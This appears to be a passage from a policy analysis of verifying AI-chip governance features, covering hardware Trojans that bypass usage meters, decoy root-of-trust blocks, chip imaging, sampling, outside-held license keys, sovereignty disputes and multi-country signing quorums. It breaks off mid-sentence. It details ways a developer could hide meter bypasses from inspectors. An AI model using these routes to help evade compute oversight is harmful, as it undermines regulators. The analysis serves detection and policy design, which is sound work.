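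An AI developer that designs its own accelerators is often the integrator too. It also decides how to test the finished chips, and testing is when someone might otherwise notice a Trojan.

Users of a closed chip normally trust both that its design is secure and that the manufacturer built that design, a distinction Bellemare (2024) draws in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*. Comparing a chip with its design files tests only whether the manufacturer followed the design. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier who distrusts the designer also needs evidence that the files contain no back door.

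### Where a bypass could sit

| Place | When the company sets it | Is it the same in every chip? | What could reveal a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | When it finishes the design | Yes, in all chips printed with the same masks | Design review and imaging |
| Fixed boot code | Usually when it finishes the design | Usually | Reading the code and comparing it with the memory in a finished chip |
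| Fuse settings | During testing and provisioning, or later | Not necessarily | Checks on many individual chips |
| Firmware | With any update | Not necessarily | Source review and attestation |
| Test modes | With the design, though engineers can turn them on later | The mode is, but its use may not be | Design review, and a signed record of whether the mode is on |

A mask is the stencil through which a foundry prints one layer of a chip. A change in a mask appears in every chip that the foundry prints with it, so a single chip contains all the evidence, and the company cannot remove that evidence later. But a machine blows fuses one chip at a time, so a company could give 50 chips out of 100,000 a different setting. It could also blow more fuses after the inspector has left.

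A company that controls its own firmware would therefore have little reason to hide a bypass in the circuit. Circuit Trojans become a more serious concern once outsiders control the keys and approve the firmware, because the company then loses the easier ways to cheat.

### Reading the design and proving parts of it

Designers describe a chip in a hardware description language, which looks much like ordinary source code. Software turns this description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, which gives the exact shapes the foundry will print. A reviewer would start with the source, since it is the easiest version to read. They would follow a count from the arithmetic circuits through the meter to the signed report, and list every signal that could stop, reset or overwrite the count.

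A dishonest designer might not need to add a bypass, because its engineers could find an accidental flaw in the security circuits and leave it there. Such flaws are common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. A reviewer who finds a flaw usually cannot tell whether it is deliberate, but can insist that the company fix it before manufacture.

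Formal verification is more reliable than reading because it proves mathematically that a circuit obeys a stated rule in every possible case. For example, a toy counter might hold a number from 0 to 15 and have two inputs, one that signals an operation and one that turns on a test mode. The rule is that each operation raises the number by one, with 15 going back to 0, and that the number otherwise stays the same. There are 16 × 2 × 2 = 64 cases, so a computer can check them all. If the counter ignores operations in test mode, the rule fails in 16 cases. An ordinary test that never turned on the test mode would miss this.

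A real 64-bit counter has far too many cases to check one by one, so verification tools analyze them in groups. This analysis takes a lot of expert labor and is difficult for complex hardware, although Baker and colleagues expected progress in AI to make it cheaper. For now, the method suits a small security block much better than a whole accelerator.

A proof also covers only the rules someone wrote down. The toy counter may correctly count every signal it receives, but if part of the chip's arithmetic circuitry is not connected to it, the reported total would be wrong even though the proof is valid.

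### Matching the layout to the design

Outsiders who have reviewed the source still need to confirm that the layout came from it. They could rerun the design software and compare the results, but the software may produce a different layout each time, and a single modern design can require 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, according to figures that Baker and colleagues cite. They could instead work backward from the layout to the netlist, as chip companies already do when they investigate failures or intellectual property disputes. Baker and colleagues still list checking a scanned layout against its source as an open research problem.

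The foundry could help with a simpler check. To have chips made, the company must send the foundry a layout file. An inspector could ask the foundry for the file's hash and compare it with the hash of the file that outsiders reviewed. The company could not then show reviewers one design and have another manufactured, unless the foundry lied or the company placed a second, undeclared order. Inspectors would still need to check that the chips in the data center match the reviewed layout, which is much closer to the problem that most Trojan researchers study.

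### What the imaging experiments found

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well a microscope could find small alterations in four real chips, from the 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer generations. These names once referred to the size of a chip's features, and smaller numbers still mean newer, denser chips.

A chip's logic consists mostly of standard cells, ready-made groups of transistors that each do a simple job. One team could not change finished chips, so it altered ten cells in each chip's design files instead. Compared with its files, each chip then seemed to have an added logic cell in four places and the wrong cell in six.

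The other team did not know where the changes were. It milled open each chip's package, etched away silicon from the back and photographed the bottom layer with a scanning electron microscope. It then used software to search for logic cells where the file showed only filler, and for cells that looked different from others with the same label.

| Generation | Cells | Area | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
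|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. That is a good result, but all three misses were on the newest chip, a 28-nanometer one. Dirt was part of the problem, because one speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on that chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The researchers thought a clean room and microscopes made for imaging chips would help.

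*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same images. It compared the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged many images of each cell type to remove noise. This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first study missed. For this task, false alarms fell from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometer chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometer chip. They rose slightly on the 40-nanometer chip and from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometer chip, where the software mistook bright spots in the images for vias.

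Dorschel and colleagues also found a problem that cleaner images would not solve. Some pairs of cells have different functions but identical via patterns, and many of these pairs consist of a cell and its logical opposite. The 28-nanometer chip's cell library had five such pairs, more than the library of any older chip. To show why this matters, the researchers designed but did not manufacture versions of a small processor in which swapping a few look-alike cells gave every program full privileges.

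The remedy is to leave look-alike cells out of the design before manufacture. Excluding the nine cell types in those five pairs increased the area of a 28-nanometer design by only 0.013%. A regulator could forbid look-alike cells in the part of an accelerator that contains the meter and the keys, and reviewers could check the layout file to confirm that the company had complied.

Both studies assumed an honest designer. If the original files had contained a Trojan, the images would have matched them and the software would not have flagged it.

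### The distance to current accelerators

Nvidia's H100, from 2022, belongs to the 4- to 5-nanometer generation. Advanced chips can pack more than 100 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to the Swiss government's *New X-ray world record*. At that density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would take up about 800 square millimeters.

Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to photograph 0.96 square millimeters of the 28-nanometer chip. At the same speed, one microscope would need about 3.4 years for a single layer of an 800-square-millimeter chip. Smaller features also require finer images. If the pixels had to be a third as wide, there would be nine times as many, and the work would take about 31 years.

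False alarms would increase too. If an accelerator had a billion logic cells, the software would flag about 62,000 of them at the rate Dorschel and colleagues achieved on the 28-nanometer chip. An analyst who spent a minute on each would need about 1,000 hours, or half a working year.

A government could speed up the imaging by using many microscopes at once. Baker and colleagues suggest examining a different layer in each of several copies of the chip and dividing each layer among several electron beams. With 100 microscopes, the 31 years would shrink to less than four months. But *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 publications on reverse-engineering hardware, reports that even one such laboratory needs equipment worth millions of dollars.

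Karadağ and colleagues found that the gap between academic research and modern chips is widening. They tried all 30 sets of tools and data released with the publications they reviewed, and could reproduce the main results with only seven. National security agencies do much of the practical work in this field, so they may be well ahead of published research.

X-rays can image a chip without removing its layers. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) describes a method with a resolution of 4 nanometers, fine enough to show the transistors in modern chips. The method needed a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and 40 hours of measurements for one image of a small sample. An upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce the measurement time to one hour.

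Laboratory X-ray machines are easier to get but much less capable. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray tomography* reports a 2026 experiment that imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometers of an old 130-nanometer chip in just over ten hours, and estimates that two hours would have been enough. If the circuitry is 3 micrometers deep, one square millimeter contains 2,500 regions of this size. Imaging them all at two hours each would take about seven months.

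An inspector would therefore probably examine only the block that contains the keys and the meter. If that block covered 2 square millimeters, the time per layer would fall from 31 years to about four weeks. The inspector would still need to check whether the rest of the chip could bypass the block.

### How many chips to inspect

Removing layers destroys a chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a share f of the chips contains an alteration and the inspector picks n chips at random, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is

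1 − (1 − f)^n

because each pick has a chance of 1 − f of being an unaltered chip. If 1% of the chips are altered and the inspector takes 300, the chance that all 300 are unaltered is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The sample therefore includes an altered chip about 95% of the time.

| Share of chips altered | Chance with 10 chips | Chance with 300 chips | Chips needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
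| 100%, as with a change in a shared mask | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 60% | 99.99% | Almost 100% | 4 |
| 1% | 10% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 26% | 2,995 |

A company has to alter many chips to falsify usage reports on a large scale. If altered chips count only half of their operations, the company must alter 60% of its chips to cut the fleet's reported total by 30%, and a sample of four would probably include an altered chip. Rare alterations matter less. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, altering 0.1% would affect 100 chips, which at 4 × 10^14 operations a second each would need about eight years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Altering 1%, or 1,000 chips, would be enough to reach it in under ten months, so a sample of 300 is about the right size for detecting alterations at that level.

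The formula also assumes that the inspector recognizes every altered chip in the sample. If the inspector recognizes each one with a 50% chance, f falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of finding at least one among 300 chips drops from 95% to 78%. But if every altered chip contains the same swap of look-alike cells, the inspector will miss it under the microscope in all 300. For a change in a shared mask, it is better to examine a few chips thoroughly with several methods than to repeat one method on hundreds.

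A company might also use a second set of masks for a small part of its production. The inspector should therefore choose chips from the whole fleet and from every batch, and keep hold of each one until it reaches the laboratory, so that nobody can swap it.

Fuses require larger samples than masks do, because each chip can have its own settings. A chip can report these settings electronically, but the report passes through circuits the suspect designed. Imaging can read the settings independently. Bellemare considers this a weakness of fuses, because an attacker could read a secret key the same way. But imaging is useful to an inspector who is destroying the chip anyway, as long as the verifier then revokes the chip's key.

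### Behavior and performance

A Trojan that responds to just one 64-bit number is almost impossible to find by trying inputs, because a tester making a billion attempts a second could need up to 585 years. Dorschel and colleagues recommend electrical and functional tests because they are inexpensive, but only alongside physical inspection.

A bypass for a usage meter would be harder to hide than a Trojan that acts once, because it has to keep working for weeks on thousands of chips to conceal a training run. An inspector could vary the test conditions, as with a suspected defeat device, or use sensors outside the chip to look for work that the meter missed. But a bypass that engineers turn on with a secret command could stay off during every test.

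The designer could also understate a chip's peak speed to lower the total computation that a regulator calculates from chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the new chip's performance with that of known chips. For a more precise answer, they would remove the new chip's layers, count how many operations its circuits can do per clock cycle, and measure the clock speed from its electromagnetic signals.

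Suppose the images show 20 square grids of arithmetic units, with 128 units on each side, and each unit does one multiplication and one addition per cycle. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, the chip's peak speed is

20 × 128 × 128 × 2 × 1.5 × 10^9 ≈ 9.8 × 10^14 operations per second

If the company had declared 5 × 10^14, it would have to explain the difference. This check should be much easier than searching for Trojans, because large, regular grids are easy to recognize and the inspector does not need to identify every cell.

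### Reference values from an untrusted designer

Even the hash of approved firmware needs checking if it comes from the designer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company and the verifier produce reference values together by simulating an honest start-up on a machine that keeps the company's code confidential and recording the resulting measurements. The verifier would then have the expected values without seeing the code.

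For this to work, the verifier needs an accurate description of how the chip starts and a machine it has independent reasons to trust. A confidential-computing machine from the company's own data center would not qualify.

Nothing measures the first code that runs at start-up, so boot code containing a bypass could report the hash of a version without one. Baker and colleagues therefore propose imaging the memory that holds this code. This memory is a small part of the chip, and inspectors could compare its contents with the code they had reviewed. If the code is in read-only memory that the foundry prints with a mask, inspectors would need to image only one chip from each set of masks.

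### Open designs and decoys

Regulators benefit from Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, because anyone can read its design. Rival governments can examine the same files without asking the company's permission, and one formal proof can apply to every chip that uses the same version.

But publishing the design files does not prove that a particular chip contains that design. Bellemare calls the missing evidence "proof of fabrication" and proposes obtaining it partly by imaging chips.

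Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier must confirm that an open root of trust is really part of how the chip works. An accelerator might contain a genuine Caliptra block that starts correctly, checks both signatures on its own firmware and signs accurate reports about it. The block would pass every check made on it, even if the accelerator's arithmetic circuits took their instructions from somewhere else.

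To rule this out, an inspector would need to establish several facts about the surrounding circuit:

- The accelerator cannot load or run code that the block has not checked or measured.
- The meter receives a signal from every arithmetic unit.
- No other circuit can read the signing key or use it without the block's control.
- No test mode can bypass these connections without leaving a record that the block signs.

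The company designs all of these connections itself and usually does not make them public. Caliptra's developers cannot vouch for them because they do not know how each company will connect the block.

An inspector can quickly test for a crude decoy by withholding permission. If the chip still computes when given unapproved firmware, the block does not govern it. If the chip refuses, the inspector has learned only that the block works under those conditions. Petrie's proposal to scatter thousands of licensing blocks through the circuit would make a decoy harder to build, since each block controls an operation the chip needs. But someone would still have to check the layout for a second set of circuits without blocks.

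### Cost and trade secrets

If inspectors destroyed 300 accelerators at $30,000 each, a 2023 H100 price that Baker and colleagues cite, the chips would cost $9 million, or 0.3% of the price of a 100,000-chip fleet. The microscopes and analysts would probably cost more than the chips. If imaging even one layer of a small security block took four weeks per chip, one microscope would need 23 years to get through all 300.

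A serious problem would cost far more to fix after the company had installed its chips, because firmware updates cannot repair most hardware flaws. Replacing 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. Outsiders should therefore review the design before the company orders its masks, when a correction may require only some engineering time and a delay. The delay could still be expensive, since a few months matter in a competitive market.

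O'Gara and colleagues note that companies may worry about their trade secrets. This concern is reasonable because a full set of design files would show a competitor how an accelerator achieves its speed. Imaging a finished chip can reveal much of the same information, so the laboratory doing the imaging would need security as strict as the reviewers'.

Baker and colleagues think these disclosures may harm the company less than they appear to, because it would gain confidence in its own security and thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs. The theft argument is weak, because a company whose designs one rival has stolen still has good reason to hide them from the others. Reviewers could reduce the risk by working on offline computers at the company's premises and taking away only their conclusions.

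The company could disclose less by showing reviewers only the security block, but then they could not rule out that the block was a decoy. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the block and let a few reviewers confidentially examine its connections to the rest of the chip. They would need to confirm that each arithmetic unit reports to the meter and is controlled by the block, but would not need to see how the units work internally.

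The company could also put the governance feature on a separate, simpler chip from an older generation. Puschner and colleagues found every alteration they were looking for on chips of 40 nanometers and above, so inspectors could examine such a chip much more reliably than a modern accelerator. It would also contain few of the company's trade secrets. But the company could move the accelerator and leave the separate chip behind, and the separate chip would receive only the signals the accelerator sent it.

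## Security and sovereignty objections to keys held by outsiders

Regulators have good reason not to rely on keys that only the AI developer holds, but giving a key to an outsider creates new dangers. Thieves could steal it, a failure at the outsider's office could leave chips without licenses, or a government could use it to pressure a company or another country. How serious these dangers are depends largely on whether the key can stop chips or only check what they report.

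### An off-switch for hospitals

An AI developer that also runs a search engine and a cloud service may use the same chips for those services and for training models. Hospitals and defense agencies could then depend on chips that a regulator wants to control because of the training runs. If those chips needed licenses from one outside office, an attack on that office could stop them all.

Nvidia made a similar argument in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 statement by its chief security officer. The company's GPUs are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. Nvidia called built-in off-switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It argued that good security uses several layers so that no single failure can shut a system down, and that an off-switch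 creates a single point of failure.

Part of the statement is about controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, and a license requirement set out in law would not be one of those. But the argument about single points of failure is just as strong when everybody knows about the switch.

Renewing licenses early can reduce the danger. If licenses last three days and chips renew them only when they run out, with renewals spread evenly, an outage at the issuer stops a third of the fleet within a day. If chips renew every day instead, each has at least two days left when the outage begins, so a one-day outage stops only the few chips that restart during it, because in Petrie's design they need new licenses immediately.

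If an outsider's key can only verify reports from the chips, the outsider's failure cannot interrupt services that run on them. A verifier that fails for a week leaves a gap in the regulator's records, but hospitals that rely on the chips are unaffected. However, the regulator cannot use such a key to stop a chip.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise: chips with expired authorization would fall back to a "baseline ruleset" instead of switching off. Small clusters could still run anything, and large ones could run workloads that the authorities had irrevocably approved. For example, a hospital's approved image-reading model would keep working while the company was barred from large new training runs. This is probably the best answer for a fleet with many kinds of customers, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be technically very challenging in early versions.

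### The dispute over chip tracking

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a critic of the Chip Security Act, warns that tracking chips could be dangerous even if outsiders cannot stop any of them from running. American and allied governments would use many of the same chips as foreign buyers, so an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking feature might learn where sensitive government systems are. Older chips could keep the flaw for as long as they are in use.

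A developer's data centers are large and hard to hide, so their location is less of a secret. But a record of which chips served a defense customer would be worth stealing, so a regulator should not collect that record unless it needs to.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warns that unproven security features could undermine global trust in American chips. CCIA and other trade associations asked lawmakers to evaluate the technology with NIST and the industry before requiring it. But six other companies told congressional leaders that better verification would bring more sales and faster export approvals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The office of Senator Cotton, a sponsor of the bill, concedes that "no tool is foolproof".

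The trade associations' request is reasonable, especially for a key that can stop chips. It is a reason to test a feature first on a small part of a fleet, which a company that runs its own chips could easily do.

### What Clipper and *Keys under doormats* show

Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy both cite the Clipper chip. Two US agencies each held half of every Clipper key so that the government could decrypt messages. According to the Center, only one commercial phone ever used the chip. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in it.

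Blaze found a way for users to lock the government out, although the Center describes this flaw as allowing unauthorized access through the back door. Each Clipper chip sent a block of data that investigators needed to find the right key. The receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum, so a random fake had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, and a computer could keep trying fakes until one passed. This warning is even more relevant to governance features, because the most likely attacker is an operator who wants to evade them.

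*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) makes the broader case against such schemes. In it, 15 computer scientists and security experts examined demands for police access to all encrypted data. They warned that the access keys would be a concentrated target, and that extra features make a system more complex and therefore harder to secure. Engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several people, but police wanted access too quickly for either.

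The need for speed differs between governance keys:

| Outsider's key | How often the outsider uses it | Can it stay offline? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware countersignature | Perhaps a few times a month | Yes |
| Endorsement of new chips | At signing ceremonies | Yes |
| Verifier's signature | With every report | No, but it cannot stop a chip |
| License signature | At least once a second for 100,000 chips that renew daily | No, and chips stop without it |

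The objection is therefore strongest against licenses and much weaker against a countersignature on firmware.

Another difference is that Clipper's keys decrypted private messages. Someone who steals a decryption key may be able to read every message they recorded earlier. A stolen signing key lets a thief forge new statements but reveals no old secrets, and verifiers can stop accepting it once they learn of the theft.

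However, attackers do not always need the key. Abelson and colleagues describe how unknown parties wiretapped 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. The wiretappers used an interface for lawful wiretaps in a telephone switch owned by Vodafone Greece. When the US National Security Agency tested switches with similar interfaces, it found security problems in every one. An off-switch could be dangerous even if the regulator never used it and guarded its key perfectly.

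### The stolen Microsoft key

Keeping every key inside the company is not safe either. In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to forge login tokens and break into the email accounts of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, the key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open business and government accounts too. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing keys by hand that year after a large cloud outage and had not finished automating the process. Fear of another outage left an old key in use, and the same could easily happen with governance keys.

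The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did because it had paid extra for a log. The hackers stole about 60,000 of the department's emails. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how they had got the key, including that they had used a quantum computer or that a corrupt insider had taken it, but nine months later it still did not know.

This weakens the claim that giving an outsider a key would replace safe custody with risky custody, but it doesn't show that a regulator would protect the key better than Microsoft. Abelson and colleagues point to the US Office of Personnel Management, whose poor security let attackers steal sensitive records belonging to many federal agencies.

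A second key holder makes theft more dangerous if either key alone can approve firmware, because thieves then have two targets and need only one. If the chip requires both signatures, as Caliptra can, theft becomes less dangerous because a thief with only the company's key cannot install firmware. An outside countersignature would therefore protect even a company that never tried to cheat.

The Board recommends replacing keys often, perhaps monthly, and storing them in isolated systems. Frequent replacement conflicts with Petrie's idea of building a license issuer's public key into the circuit, because nobody could replace that key if the matching private key were stolen.

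Google also records every login credential it issues in a database where possible, so it can recognize a forged one even if the signature is valid. A license issuer could do the same. The verifier would then query each chip for the licenses it had used, and a license missing from the database would show that someone else was signing them.

### China's questions about the H20

If an outsider has to hold a key, other governments will ask which country that outsider answers to. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. The US government had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*).

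The regulator said that, according to unnamed American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. China's state news agency, Xinhua (2025), reports that the regulator acted under laws on network security, data security and personal information. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone control or access them remotely.

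An appeal to unnamed experts is weak evidence of a back door, and China also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases of American chips. But the regulator could point to the Chip Security Act, which US lawmakers had introduced that May. Although the bill had not moved through Congress, it was already giving a foreign government a reason to distrust the chips. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a tracking mandate would make the US government appear to control American AI technology more tightly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that buyers who believed this might turn to Chinese suppliers.

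Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter, because a company cannot prove that a closed design has no backdoor. Open designs and inspections of finished chips would help, but a foreign government would want to choose the inspectors. Inspection would not be enough for an openly declared governance key, because the foreign government would already know that the key existed and would still object to who held it.

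### American clouds in Europe

Europeans have a similar concern about American cloud companies. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that a US company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. Abelson and colleagues had already asked whether German and French organizations would use systems that gave the US government access to their data if they could choose local systems that didn't.

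If accelerators required a US license key, this concern would cover stopping services as well as reading data. An official in Washington could shut down chips in Frankfurt without entering the building or asking a German court for permission.

The sovereignty objection is serious, but the US government can already order an American company to cut off a sanctioned customer, and the company can do so in minutes because it runs the machines. A license key would let the government act faster, before the company could refuse or go to court. But if a European body had to agree before anyone could stop chips in Europe, Europeans would have more control than they have now. Sovereignty is therefore a good argument against giving the key to a single government, but not against every outside key.

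### The country that hosts the data center

A country that hosts a foreign company's data center supplies the land and electricity, but people elsewhere hold the keys that control the chips. Even if it sends police into the building, it cannot sign a license or approve firmware without those keys.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that chips in untrusted countries wipe their memory, and perhaps disable themselves permanently, if the authorities seize them. The sensor that triggers this would be self-contained so nobody could set it off remotely, which protects the host country from a foreign official who wants to shut down its chips. But inspectors sent by the host's own courts might destroy the evidence by opening the enclosure.

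Separate keys for each region would give the host country more say. A Brazilian agency, for example, could countersign firmware for chips in Brazil, and a thief who stole its key could not affect chips anywhere else. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends separate keys for each cloud customer for much the same reason.

Abelson and colleagues doubted that keys for each country could work on phones, because travelers carry phones across borders. Accelerators move much less often, so a company could give them new keys when it relocates them. Training runs that use several regions are a harder problem. If a company performs 6 × 10^24 operations in each of two regions, each regional verifier counts a total below the EU's threshold of 10^25, although the full run used 1.2 × 10^25. The verifiers would have to share their figures, and some governments might refuse to allow that.

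Regional keys also don't protect the company from the host government. A government that holds the only license key for its territory could threaten to stop the chips there unless the company lowered its prices or handed over data.

### Secrets, outages and coercion

Usage reports can reveal business secrets. A rival who saw a developer's daily totals could tell when a large training run began and roughly how big it was. Cloud customers might worry that the same reports would show how much computing they use. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralize power.

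Narrow reports largely solve the first of these problems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes chips that exchange signed records of their work and publish only a conclusion. If three groups of chips contributed 2, 3 and 4 × 10^24 operations to a model, the report could give the total as "less than 10^25" without revealing the exact figure or each group's share. For claims that software cannot check automatically, the paper suggests letting a verifier's representative read the detailed records in a controlled room and take away only what they remember.

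A narrow report gives an investigator little information, though. A regulator that suspected fraud would want the underlying figures, so the company should have to keep them and a court should be able to order their release.

Liability is more a problem for lawmakers than for engineers. Suppose a regulator's software wrongly refuses licenses for 20,000 chips for a day. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, the company loses $1.44 million in rental income, and a hospital that relied on the chips and had to postpone operations could claim much more. The hospital's contract is with the company, which did nothing wrong, and the regulator may have legal immunity. Unless lawmakers decide in advance who pays, companies will reasonably resist giving anyone a key that can stop chips.

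Delaying a shutdown order while the company appeals would prevent many mistakes, but a company that was breaking the rules could use the time to finish. A fleet of 100,000 chips as fast as those in the earlier examples could pass the EU's threshold in three days. A fairer order might stop large training runs immediately and leave everything else running during the appeal, but the chips would need a reliable way to distinguish large training runs from other work.

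Whoever controls licenses could also punish a company for political reasons or help its rival. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement. Aarne and Petrie describe an even stronger safeguard, in which a license from any one of several major states is enough, so a shutdown would require all of them to refuse. But one lenient state could then keep a dangerous project running.

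*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that chips configured only for verification would give states no coercive power they lacked before. This is slightly overstated, because a government that knows exactly what a company is training can make more effective threats. But it would still have to carry out those threats through courts and police, which is slower and more visible than withholding a license.

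Public logs would make secret abuse harder. Outsiders would have to record every signature in a log that nobody can edit without being detected. A refusal produces no signature, so the log should also include every request and the time of the answer. To protect trade secrets, outsiders could publish hashes immediately and the full records months later. Someone who stole a key would not log forged signatures, so chips would have to reject any signature without proof that it was in the log.

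| Reply | What it answers | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Keys that verify but cannot stop | Shutdowns, and liability for them | Leaks from reports, and the need for some other way to enforce rules |
| Quorums across institutions or countries | Theft of one key, and control by one government | Collusion, delay and the loss of a member |
| Narrow reports | Most risks to trade secrets and customer privacy | Shutdowns and foreign control |
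| Delayed effect with appeal | Mistaken or unfair orders | Sudden outages, stolen keys, and violators who finish during the delay |
| Public logs | Secret misuse by the key holder | Open misuse by a government that doesn't mind publicity |
| Separate keys for each region | Foreign control, and the spread of damage from one theft | Pressure from the host country, and training runs that cross regions |

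### Three countries and one withdrawal

A quorum of countries looks like the best answer to the sovereignty objection, but its members may quarrel. For example, countries A, B and C might oversee the chip fleet of a company based in A, with data centers in all three. They adopt Aarne and Petrie's basic design. All three must sign any new firmware, each version expires after three months, and any two can renew the current version.

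The chips install version 12 on day 0. On day 30, A imposes sanctions on C that bar the company from sending anything to C's agency, including source code. On day 40, researchers find a security hole, and the company writes version 13 to close it. A and B sign version 13, but C will not approve code it has not seen. On day 90, A and B extend version 12, which keeps the hospitals online but leaves the hole in the chips.

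Other signing rules would have produced different problems:

| Rule | What happens when C stops signing | Who could abuse the rule |
|---|---|---|
| All three sign new versions and extensions | Every chip stops on day 90 | Any one country, by threatening to let the chips expire |
| All three sign new versions, any two extend | Chips keep running without security fixes | Any two, by refusing extensions until the third gives in |
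| All three sign new versions, any one extends | Chips keep running without security fixes | Any one, by secretly keeping old rules on its own chips |
| Any two sign new versions and extensions | Security fixes and rule changes continue | Any two, by writing rules that harm the third |

The second rule is the best starting point, but it needs an exception for security fixes. Two signatures could be enough if hashes showed that the new version had not changed the meter, the license check or the list of signers. Version 13 could then have gone out around day 42 without giving A and B power over C.

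Under the third rule, no two countries could stop the chips, but a country could approve a stricter version with the others and then secretly extend the old one for itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each country's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

If C leaves for good, A and B will want to replace it, but changing the list of signers normally requires C's signature. Petrie and Aarne allow for updates that change the rules for accepting later updates, so the three countries could agree on an exit clause at the start. For example, if a country signed nothing for 180 days, the other two could give its place to a reserve member, D.

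This clause would tempt A to use sanctions to push C out. A chip that counts the days since C last signed cannot distinguish a refusal by C from a case where A's law prevented C from reviewing the code. The replacement should therefore also require D's signature, and D should sign only if C had a fair chance to take part. A could avoid the dispute by exempting the exchange of firmware and signatures from its sanctions.

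If the chips in the company's data center in C depend on the shared quorum, A and B can let them expire, and C will see this as a foreign off-switch on its own territory. If C instead has a regional key that is sufficient by itself, it can seize the building and keep the chips running without outside checks. No arrangement of keys satisfies both sides. The countries would have to choose between these options before the company built the data center, and C might refuse to host it if the chips depended on the shared quorum.

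The worst case is that C has secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips before it withdraws. C's chips are then unrestricted, while those in A and B remain bound by rules that nobody can relax without C's signature. Aarne and Petrie warn that even the possibility of being trapped this way could make binding rules unacceptable to major states. An exit clause would still leave A and B bound for 180 days, so it should let them release their own chips much sooner if C stops allowing checks.

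Keys used only for verification would avoid this problem. If C withdrew, its reports would stop, so A and B would know at once and could respond without C's help. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable for this reason, provided it addressed the risks that led the countries to make it.

They also model when leaving would be tempting at all, using two rival blocs instead of three countries. In a simplified example, the existing balance of power is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth 1.5 and losing it is worth 0. If leaving first gives a 75% chance of winning, it is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, which is more than staying. A 10% chance that the race ends in catastrophe lowers this to about 1.01 if a catastrophe is no worse than losing, and to about 0.91 if it is worth −1. In the second case staying is the better choice, but only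 for a government that believes the danger is real.

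## Monitoring the data center instead of the chip

A regulator who holds none of the keys in a company's accelerators can still measure the electricity entering the data center and the heat leaving it, whatever the firmware reports. A power meter also avoids most of the objections to outside keys, because it cannot stop a chip and its failure doesn't interrupt service.

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization RAND, describe six layers of verification, each of which could reveal violations largely without the others:

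1. security features in the chips
2. taps on the network
3. analog sensors, which record physical quantities such as power
4. whistleblower programs
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence agencies

A regulator needs to know whether the company described its declared work accurately, whether its known data centers also did undeclared work, and whether it has data centers the regulator doesn't know about. Only the first question depends on trustworthy reports from the company's chips. Taps and sensors help most with detecting undeclared work at known sites.

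### What 21,600 megawatt-hours can show

Suppose the 10,000-chip fleet from the earlier example draws 1 kilowatt per chip, including cooling and other overhead. Over 90 days it uses

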